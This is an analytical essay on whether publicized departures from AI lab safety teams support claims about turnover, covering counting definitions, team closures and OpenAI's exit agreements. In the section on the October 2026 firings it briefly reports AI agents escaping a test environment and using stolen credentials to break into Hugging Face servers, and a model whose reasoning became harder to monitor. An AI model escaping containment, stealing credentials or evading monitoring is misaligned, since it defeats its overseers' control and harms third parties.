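# What publicized departures from AI lab safety teams show about staff turnover

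## Safety teams at AI labs and how turnover is measured

Since 2023, a series of researchers who worked on reducing the risks of artificial intelligence have publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI companies. Some announced their resignations on social media, others lost their jobs in disputes that newspapers covered, and several companies closed whole teams. Commentators often read these departures as a sign that AI companies cannot retain safety staff. When another OpenAI safety head left, Gizmodo compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, because both have "lots of turnover". Turnover also has a technical meaning, and calculating it requires more information than a list of people who left.

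### Frontier labs and their safety staff

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. In *Leading AI companies*, the research group Epoch AI counts only a handful of companies and laboratories behind the most powerful systems. Almost any list would include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and xAI.

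California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines which companies count as frontier AI developers (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI policy documents). A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's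 control.

Safety staff are the people whose main job at an AI lab is to study or reduce the risks of its models. Some of them work on systems that do not exist yet. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes a group at OpenAI that looked for ways to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing a catastrophe. OpenAI uses the term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Jan Leike co-led the company's Superalignment team until May 2024. In his resignation statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *OpenAI: Exodus*, Leike looked back on roughly three years of safety research at OpenAI. That research included InstructGPT, a language model that learned from human ratings of its answers, and early research on how people can supervise models doing work that is hard to check.

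Other safety staff work on products already on sale. Microsoft's "ethics and society" team, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, helped product groups turn the company's AI principles into design decisions. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might do harm. It also wrote a memo warning that Bing Image Creator could produce near-copies of living artists' work. Employees cited two remedies from the memo and told Platformer that Microsoft had adopted neither. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

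The two kinds of work overlap. Goldman points out that some of the most effective ways of stopping today's chatbots from writing malware or giving instructions for bioweapons came from people whose main concern was AGI. People disagree about whether to count an ethics team and a Superalignment team together, and the choice changes any figure for how many safety staff leave.

### Why outsiders watch who leaves

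Safety staff know much more than outsiders about a lab's unreleased models, how it divides computing power among its teams, and who wins its internal arguments. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders could not have established from public documents that his team was short of computing power. Most people who leave give far less detail, so observers have to guess. In one of the reactions that Mowshowitz collected in May 2024, Arthur Breitman thought the most likely explanation was a shift in priorities that left safety teams short of staff and chips. He had low confidence that this was correct, but high confidence that it was close to the best guess an outsider could make.

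Departures also affect public opinion. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026) also covered the resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

Goldman cites the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun as thinking that the safety community exaggerates the danger AI poses to humanity. Readers who agree with them have less reason to worry about departures from safety teams. There are also more ordinary explanations for the departures. When OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026, the company's research chief, Mark Chen, said that faster training and release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo's charitable interpretation was that the industry is immature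 and still moving its safety checks around, and Gizmodo had no direct evidence for a more troubling one.

What departing employees say and how many of them leave are evidence about different things. Leike's statement would be evidence about OpenAI's priorities even if nobody else had resigned that year. The number of departures helps show whether a lab keeps enough experienced people to do the work. A team that loses a third of its members every year loses know-how and half-finished projects, whatever their reasons for leaving. Claims about an "exodus" concern this kind of loss, so supporting them requires knowing what share of the staff left over a given period.

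### Turnover and retention

Personnel departments use two measures. SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, gives these formulas:

Turnover rate = departures during the period ÷ average headcount during the period × 100

Retention rate = members of the starting group still employed at the end ÷ size of the starting group × 100

Take an invented lab that begins the year with 40 safety staff and ends it with 60. Ten people leave during the year, and 8 of those ten belonged to the original 40. Average headcount is (40 + 60) ÷ 2 = 50, so turnover is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Of the original 40, 32 remain, so retention is 32 ÷ 40, or 80%. (The lab must have hired 30 people to grow by 20 while losing ten, and 2 of the 30 were gone by December.)

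The two figures add up to 100% here only by coincidence. If all ten leavers had been new hires, turnover would still be 20%, but retention would be 100%, because all of the original 40 would still be there. Sharlyn Lauby, a consultant whom SHRM quotes, describes some jobs as a "revolving door", where the people passing through raise turnover without affecting retention.

Growth also makes the two measures diverge. If the lab had hired enough people to end the year with 160 safety staff, its average headcount would be 100, and the same ten departures would give a turnover rate of 10%. Retention would stay at 80%. A lab that hires quickly can therefore report falling turnover while its veterans leave as fast as before. Turnover shows how large a share of its workforce a lab must replace each year, but retention is the better guide to whether the people who set up a safety program are still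 there to run it.

Sources differ on which departures to count. SHRM's article advises leaving out terminations and layoffs, so that turnover covers only people who chose to leave. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, counts every separation from the payroll and classifies each as a quit, a layoff or discharge, or another type of separation, such as a retirement or death. The count excludes job changes within the same location.

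In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company cited violations of its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The three firings count as turnover under the Bureau's definition but not under SHRM's advice. The Bureau's definition seems better here because it does not require an outsider to decide who was right about the firings. It also keeps quits as a separate category.

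Turnover rates also depend on the period they cover. The Bureau's annual average rates are averages of monthly rates, so the invented lab's ten departures would appear as about 1.7%, not 20%. Both numbers are correct, but comparing one lab's monthly rate with another's yearly rate would introduce an error of a factor of twelve.

### What one publicized exit supplies

A news story about a resignation gives one departure for the numerator of a turnover rate. It usually doesn't give the headcount for the denominator, the number of other people who left, or the period over which to count them.

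Safety headcounts at AI labs are hard to find, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, had to use a rough estimate. According to a summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson estimated that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI accounts for around 200 of them and xAI for two or three. Mentat objects that nobody has defined what the count measures, which is a serious problem for calculating a turnover rate from it. The three firings of October 2026 amount to 1.5% of a safety staff of 200, but would be 15% of a specialist team of 20.

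The labs could resolve the question by publishing their own staffing numbers, but SB 53 does not require developers to include safety headcount in their risk frameworks or transparency reports. Job advertisements cannot replace those numbers. Epoch AI, which collects the advertisements, warns that they show the roles a company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that a single listing may lead to ten hires or none.

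Missing exits make the estimate too low. If only two of the invented lab's ten leavers attract notice, an outsider who knows the average headcount will calculate 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, when the true figure is 20%. Using too small a headcount makes the estimate too high, and an estimate built from press reports can easily contain both errors. They may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. The best-known estimate, a former employee's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, depends on having both the number of departures and the headcount right.

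The period is the easiest of the three to overlook. Departures make news when they cluster. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers had quit OpenAI and Anthropic within the past week. Suppose three of the invented lab's ten departures fell in one such week. Three out of 50 is 6% in a week, which becomes a misleading 312% when annualized. A milder form of this mistake is common. Writers measure from the first dramatic resignation to the latest, which leaves out the quiet months before and after.

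Lists of people who left can also mislead about their motives. The blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (Intelligibberish, 2026) calls it striking that their message is so consistent across companies and years. Some of that consistency comes from how such lists are made, because they leave out researchers who had no message to share, such as someone who left for a better commute.

### The visible events, 2023 to 2026

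Three events from 2023 show how much headlines can differ from personnel records. On 6 March Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which Meyer (2023) took as a warning in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. The team had roughly 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 had already cut it to about seven, and Platformer reports that most members moved to other jobs inside Microsoft. About seven people therefore lost their posts in the closure itself. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing this kind of work over six years.

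Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November. According to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), most members went to the company's generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, and Meta said it wanted them closer to product development. The announcement involved no departures from the company.

Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google in May was a real departure, but he was not safety staff. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had been a vice president and engineering fellow, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He resigned so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and he added that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). The two closed teams and Hinton together account for about eight separations, of which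 about seven were safety staff on a broad definition.

| Date | Lab | Person or team | Type of event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and society team | Team closure, layoffs | Platformer |
| May 2023 | Google | Geoffrey Hinton | Resignation | DW |
| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI team | Team closure, reassignment | Reuters |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | Dismissals | Mowshowitz |
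| April 2024 | OpenAI | Daniel Kokotajlo | Resignation | Goldman |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Resignations | Goldman |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment team | Team closure | Goldman |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Miles Brundage | Departure | Gizmodo |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI | Andrea Vallone | Departure | Gizmodo |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment team | Team closure | Gizmodo |
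| February 2026 | OpenAI | Zoë Hitzig | Resignation | Intelligibberish |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma | Resignation | Intelligibberish |
| 2026, after February | OpenAI | Josh Achiam, Johannes Heidecke | Departures | Gizmodo |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon | Resignation | Nolan |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Dismissals | Chan |

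Thirteen of the sixteen people in the table worked at OpenAI. OpenAI may lose safety staff faster than its rivals do, but it also seems to employ more of them, and its disputes may get more coverage. We can't distinguish these explanations from a list of names. A turnover rate for each lab would help considerably, but can one be calculated from publicized departures?

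## What counts as a departure from a safety team

Anyone calculating a turnover rate first has to decide which events count as departures. Articles about AI labs put at least five kinds of event side by side:

- Resignation: an employee chooses to leave the company.
- Dismissal: the company ends the employment, for whatever reason.
- Change of role: an employee gives up a safety job but stays at the company.
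- Team closure: the company ends a team as a unit, and its members may leave or may simply get new managers.
- Exit from another department: someone who did not work on a safety team leaves and gives safety as a reason.

Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' definition, a safety team's turnover includes both resignations and dismissals of its own staff. An employee who moves from safety work to another role at the same company has not separated from the company. When someone in another department leaves the company, that separation counts toward that department's turnover.

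Gizmodo's 2026 timeline of OpenAI's safety troubles has eight entries. Five are departures (Leike, Brundage, Vallone, Achiam and Heidecke), two are team closures, and one is Achiam's change of title five months before he left. Gizmodo called it a basic timeline and never presented it as a count, but a reader could easily mistake all eight entries for departures.

### Resignation or dismissal

Four departures from OpenAI's safety staff became public in the first three days of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). On 3 October, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay on why he had quit.

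Korbak and Balesni both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Chan recounts that in July, a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company.

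By 9 October OpenAI had not disclosed how it believed the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It wrote that a thorough investigation had found the violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Chan quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

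In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations they had heard. They denied leaking information about Astra to a news site. Astra was a new OpenAI model whose reasoning was reportedly harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the kind of investigation he was working on. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says he checked in with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

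The allegation against Wang concerned an executive's email. She had access to it for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. IT did not do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

An outsider can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has named a category of misconduct without giving examples, and the three researchers have given details that can't be compared with the company's evidence. The exits still count as dismissals, since both sides agree that the company ended the employment. OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the three, which could describe a resignation, but Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

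Robinson resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he had written the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) summarizes Robinson's complaint that the company rushes from one launch to the next without taking the care he thinks necessary. He wanted AI labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

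Robinson's departure could support the claim that safety staff no longer want to work at OpenAI. The other three are poor evidence for it, since they wrote that they were immensely proud to have been part of the team. All four departures matter for measuring lost expertise. Korbak, for example, had been working out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and he took that knowledge with him whether or not he deserved to be fired. Dismissals may also lead to resignations. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and if they are right, some of those who remain may leave too.

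Resignations are not always free choices. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wanted to publish with fewer constraints and thought he could do more from a nonprofit. But his job had also been shrinking, as Meyer (2024) notes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Newly hired policy executives had taken over some of his near-term work, which is known in Silicon Valley as "getting layered", and his economics group was moving to a new chief economist. Meyer suggests that losing the group may have been what finally led him to resign. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work, so the parting seems to have been friendly.

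A company can push people out without dismissing them, and a count of formal dismissals will leave out these exits. Formal status is still the best basis for classifying an exit, because outsiders can usually check it but can rarely check motives.

### Changes of role

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could contribute to catastrophes such as cyberattacks or biological attacks. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. He had not contributed code for 11 years and wanted to get back to building things. The newsletter Obsolete quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

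Candela's move doesn't count toward OpenAI's turnover, because he stayed at the company. The Preparedness team still lost him as much as if he had joined a rival. A lab could move half its safety staff to product work in a year and truthfully report that none of them had left the company.

He was also the second head of Preparedness to change jobs in this way. In July 2024 OpenAI moved his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning, again without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role there who was "empowered at all". If that is true, his move probably harmed safety work at OpenAI more than most resignations would have.

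Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team until February 2026, when the company closed it and he became "chief futurist". In that job he planned to explore how AI would transform the world, according to dev.ua. He resigned in July, so a count of everyone who left the company would include him then. He was probably no longer safety staff by that point, but the case is close because it depends on whether studying AI's effects on the world amounts to studying the risks of OpenAI's models. If he wasn't, a count of safety departures could include him in February or not at all. Counting him in both months would clearly be a mistake.

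Johannes Heidecke's exit came four days after Achiam's and is much easier to classify, because he was doing safety work until he left. He had been at OpenAI since 2021, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, and had been head of safety systems for two years. He left after a restructuring that merged the safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes. His teams still existed, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The two exits that week therefore count as one or two safety departures, depending on whether Achiam's is included.

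The same problem comes up with Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the committee that took over governance of OpenAI's preparedness work when Candela changed jobs. She left the company in July 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) says she "previously" led safety teams. To classify her exit, an outsider would need to know what her job was in her last few months.

### Leavers from other departments

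Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew a lot of attention in September 2026, did not work on a safety team. Neither did Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. Balaji had concluded that the company was breaking copyright law by training models on web data, and that chatbots did society more harm than good. Meyer covered Balaji and Brundage in one article, on the grounds that both raised serious questions about OpenAI's methods and culture.

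That may be a fair way to report on a company's culture, but it distorts a turnover rate that divides by the number of safety staff alone. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, and any of them could have quit over safety. In the invented lab with an average of 50 safety staff and ten departures, also counting three outspoken engineers who left other departments would raise the apparent rate from 20% to 26%, although no more safety staff had left.

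Coverage sometimes mixes safety departures with other departures within a sentence or two. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) covered at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. Its opening summary calls one of them a safety lead and notes that their exact reasons varied, then describes the common thread as the loss of "key people tasked with keeping AI safe".

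Exits from other departments are more useful as a comparison. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and its second-in-command had all left or announced they were leaving within about a month. Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left at around the same time. One of Axios' sources described the executive departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders before an expected stock market listing. Because sales and operations lost leaders along with safety, part of the cause may be company-wide, though safety may also have had its own problems. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization.

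### Three team closures at OpenAI

OpenAI closed three teams with safety-related missions between May 2024 and February 2026. The figures below show what happened to their members around the time of each closure.

| Team | Closed | Members | Left OpenAI | Reassigned | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | About 27, including both leads | 2 | About 25 | John Schulman |
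| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Not public | 1 | The rest | Ronnie Chatterji (economics), Joshua Achiam (some projects), other teams |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | 7 or 8 | 0 | 7 or 8 | No single successor |

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The two people who left were its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that after they announced their exits, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The two departures were about 7% of the team.

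Even the date of Sutskever's departure is debatable. Personnel records would put it in May 2024, but Kahn's sources said he had played no part in directing the team since Thanksgiving 2023, after the board's failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Superalignment also lost people before and after May. Several members had left in the preceding months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. The day after Leike announced his resignation, Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI's safety team was "gradually being hollowed out", and it counted the reported firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner as part of the pattern. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became scientific lead for its alignment work but left for Anthropic in August. A later article in Fortune (2024) names him and seven others who left after the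 two leaders. Some of the 25 reassigned staff may have left that summer too, so the two departures in the table are a minimum.

AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Brundage, who led it, announced his resignation and the team's closure in the same message, which Obsolete reprinted in full. According to the message, the economics group, which had recently been part of AGI Readiness, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Other members went to various teams, and Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building. The message gives no headcount, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of the team left. Rosie Campbell, whose exit PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* covered, left after the team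 had closed, so a count of departures that ended on the day of the closure would omit her.

Mission Alignment's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and it is debatable whether that makes it a safety team. Gizmodo thought it was probably the successor to Superalignment, but Brundage's message links it more directly to AGI Readiness. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere. According to dev.ua, an OpenAI spokesperson said the team had six or seven people besides Achiam, so the total could be eight. The spokesperson said they were doing similar work but could not say where. Nobody left the company, so the closure involved no turnover.

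Across the three closures, OpenAI lost three people and moved at least 32 to other teams.

### What an observer can learn from a closure

A group can also lose many of its members without closing. In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to its board. Alongside board members, it included five senior employees: Mądry, Schulman, the safety lead Lilian Weng, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By the following April, Schulman and Weng had left the company and Mądry had moved to a role outside safety, as Obsolete reported. The committee still existed, so a list of closed teams would not include these changes.

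Over longer periods the losses can be far greater. When Brundage resigned, Obsolete looked up four papers he had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI when the papers were written, only five (17%) were still there. If people left at a steady rate over five years, about 30% of those remaining left each year. The sample is rough, because Obsolete warns that some names may appear more than once, and the authors included people who built the language model GPT-2 as well as policy researchers. OpenAI grew fast throughout this period, adding nearly 1,000 employees in the last of those years.

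A closure does offer evidence about a lab's priorities. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to this, and that once Sutskever had gone, nobody on it had enough influence to argue for more. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing the models under development than on theories about making future ones safe. Even if every member had stayed at the company, observers could reasonably have concluded from the closure that OpenAI no longer wanted a separate team for the control of superhuman AI.

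Closures also show how often work changes hands. Leadership of OpenAI's alignment research passed from Leike to Schulman in May 2024, and Schulman had left by the end of August. Any projects that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment needed another team about 16 months later. Each handover takes time and loses some knowledge, which a turnover rate does not measure when the people involved stay at the company.

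It is much harder to tell whether the work continues. OpenAI said Mission Alignment's work was now part of what the whole company does. This could be an improvement, since a specialist who works beside product engineers may catch problems earlier than one in a separate unit. But the work could also gradually stop because it is nobody's main job. To find out, someone would have to list a team's members on the day it closes and check a year later how many still work mainly on safety.

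### Counting the events of October 2026

Three definitions give different totals for the four OpenAI exits that became public at the start of October 2026. One counts only resignations, as SHRM advises. Another counts every separation among safety staff, as the Bureau would. The third counts only researchers, whether or not they resigned.

| Person | Resignations only | All separations of safety staff | Researchers only |
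|---|---|---|---|
| David Robinson | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tomek Korbak | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mikita Balesni | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jasmine Wang | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Wang's entry in the last column is debatable. Chan and CBS News call all three dismissed employees researchers, but Forlini describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team. The letter says she co-led OpenAI's safety cases program (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) and had earlier been an intern on its policy research team. Anyone who considers that work research would count three researchers. Robinson led the safety team's transparency work, which also does not clearly count as research.

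Four is the best total for a turnover rate, because all four people worked on safety and OpenAI has to replace or do without each of them. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff, which is a rough estimate, the four departures are 2% of them, and Robinson's resignation alone is 0.5%. A rate for the two researchers can't use the same 200, because that figure may well include program managers and people who write safety reports. It would require the number of researchers, which OpenAI does not publish.

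These four exits may not all have happened in October. Korbak and colleagues wrote in a letter published on 8 October that OpenAI had fired them the week before. That week began on 28 September, and the Wall Street Journal had reported the firings by 1 October, so they may have happened in September. Robinson's essay came out on 3 October, according to The News International, but he may have resigned earlier. A monthly count could therefore put anywhere from none to four of the exits in October. Quarterly figures would have the same problem, since a quarter ends with September, but a count for the whole of 2026 would include all four.

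## How a departure becomes public and why others stay quiet

All four of those OpenAI exits reached the press, so outsiders can at least argue about how to count them. Other departures never come up for argument, because nobody outside the company hears of them. The publicity rate is the share of all departures that become public, either because the leaver announces the exit with some comment or because journalists report it. For an outsider who has the right headcount and period, it works as a multiplier:

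Apparent turnover rate = true turnover rate × publicity rate

If two of the hypothetical lab's ten departures become public, the publicity rate is 20% and apparent turnover is 4%. Suppose ten more people leave the next year, average headcount is still 50, and four of the departures become public. Apparent turnover doubles to 8%, although staff are leaving at the same rate.

A leaver speaks publicly only if they are legally free to, can afford to, and want to. If eight of ten leavers are free to speak, four of those eight have something critical to say, and two of those four will say it under their own names, the lab has two public departures. A new exit contract or a change in mood could make that zero or five. A senior person's exit can become public without meeting these conditions, because the company or a newspaper will announce it whether or not the person comments.

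### OpenAI's exit agreements

Few people outside OpenAI knew how much its former employees had promised not to say until May 2024, when Piper (2024) broke the story for Vox in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The company had been giving departing staff a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised not to criticize it. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reposted, Piper explained that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

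A separation letter that Vox later obtained, and that Hasnain quotes, required departing employees with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep those units. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, includes excerpts from the agreement showing that a signer who broke it would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

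Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. According to Mowshowitz, he gave up equity that was 85% of his family's net worth, and he still had a duty to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. Few people could make that choice easily, and someone with a mortgage and a mild complaint had good reason to sign.

Sam Altman responded on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". He invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running LessWrong post about that week, reprints his response and objects that the important question was whether OpenAI had threatened to take people's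 equity, which it had. A threat that keeps everyone quiet never has to be carried out, so the fact that OpenAI never took back equity is little evidence of how well the threat worked.

More documents came out the following Wednesday. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon himself had signed the separation letter. Business Insider describes documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it broad powers over that equity. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman had known about the provision. His signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious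 and unusual".

OpenAI then began emailing former employees to release them. In some emails, the company said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. In others, it lifted only the bans on criticism and on soliciting its staff or business, and left the rest of the contract in place, including the clause that kept the contract secret.

### Five names out of 500

The Canaries post was written to find out whom OpenAI had silenced and where those people now worked. It included an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. When the post came out, five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from theirs.

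The name comes from warrant canaries. Some internet companies post a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for user data, and delete it if they receive one. The authors asked former employees who were free of the agreement to say so, so that the silence of the others would be more informative. They were particularly worried about people who now had jobs checking on AI companies, such as Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. An evaluator who has secretly promised never to criticize OpenAI has a conflict of interest that outsiders can't see.

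Piper argued in the comments that OpenAI had released many more people than these five out of 500. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them from the agreement. Many others said the same, and nobody had contacted her to say they were still bound. She knew of two kinds of exception. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, though OpenAI's personnel department released them if they asked. OpenAI had also kept the mutual agreements, in which each side had promised not to disparage the other. Sutskever had one of these, and she thought the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic probably did too.

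Two former OpenAI employees offered explanations for why so few people had announced their release. One, who had worked there in 2017, said his email allowed him to criticize the company but not to mention the agreement, so he couldn't say that he was no longer under it. He asked the personnel department for permission and got it. Jacob Hilton, whom OpenAI had also recently released, suspected that some people were still deciding what to say, that most did not want to associate themselves with a controversy, and that most had no wish to attack their old employer anyway.

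If Piper and Hilton are right, silence on the list carries almost no information about any one person. Suppose that OpenAI had really released 95% of the signers and that 1% of those it released said so in public. Before anyone looks at the list, there is a 5% chance that a given signer is still under the agreement. Learning that this person has said nothing raises the chance to 5.05%. If half of those released had spoken up, the same silence would raise it to about 9.5%. The idea needs many people to take part, and few did. (One participant in the discussion replied that silence from people in policy and evaluation jobs was more surprising, since they had a strong professional reason to clear the matter up.)

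The 1% figure suggests that lifting a legal ban on criticism has a limited effect on its own. OpenAI probably gave hundreds of people back the right to criticize it, and hardly any of them publicly mentioned being released. The figure doesn't measure how often safety staff publicize their exits, because the list covers former employees from every department over several years and the five statements were about being released, not about leaving.

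Hilton also disputed what the contract meant. The post had said it forbade any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, largely because signers promised not to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" its employees, suppliers and investors. Hilton thought this clause was only meant to stop former employees from stealing business relationships. A government tester who published a damaging evaluation of an OpenAI model might be in breach under the post's interpretation, but would probably be safe under Hilton's as long as the report was not disparaging. The authors added his objection to the post and wrote that they were not lawyers and were not confident he was wrong.

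I expect a court's reading of the agreements to matter less than the signers' own. Hilton called the agreements highly inappropriate but pointed out that enforcing one would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so their main effect depended on how restricted each person felt. He thought some signers had felt quite restricted, while others might never have noticed the clause.

### Confidentiality and informal pressure

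Beth Barnes signed the agreement when she left OpenAI and later became head of research at METR. She doubted that the agreement was the main reason people stayed quiet. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, and she had assumed that the ban did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She wrote that signing had probably affected her a little, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word.

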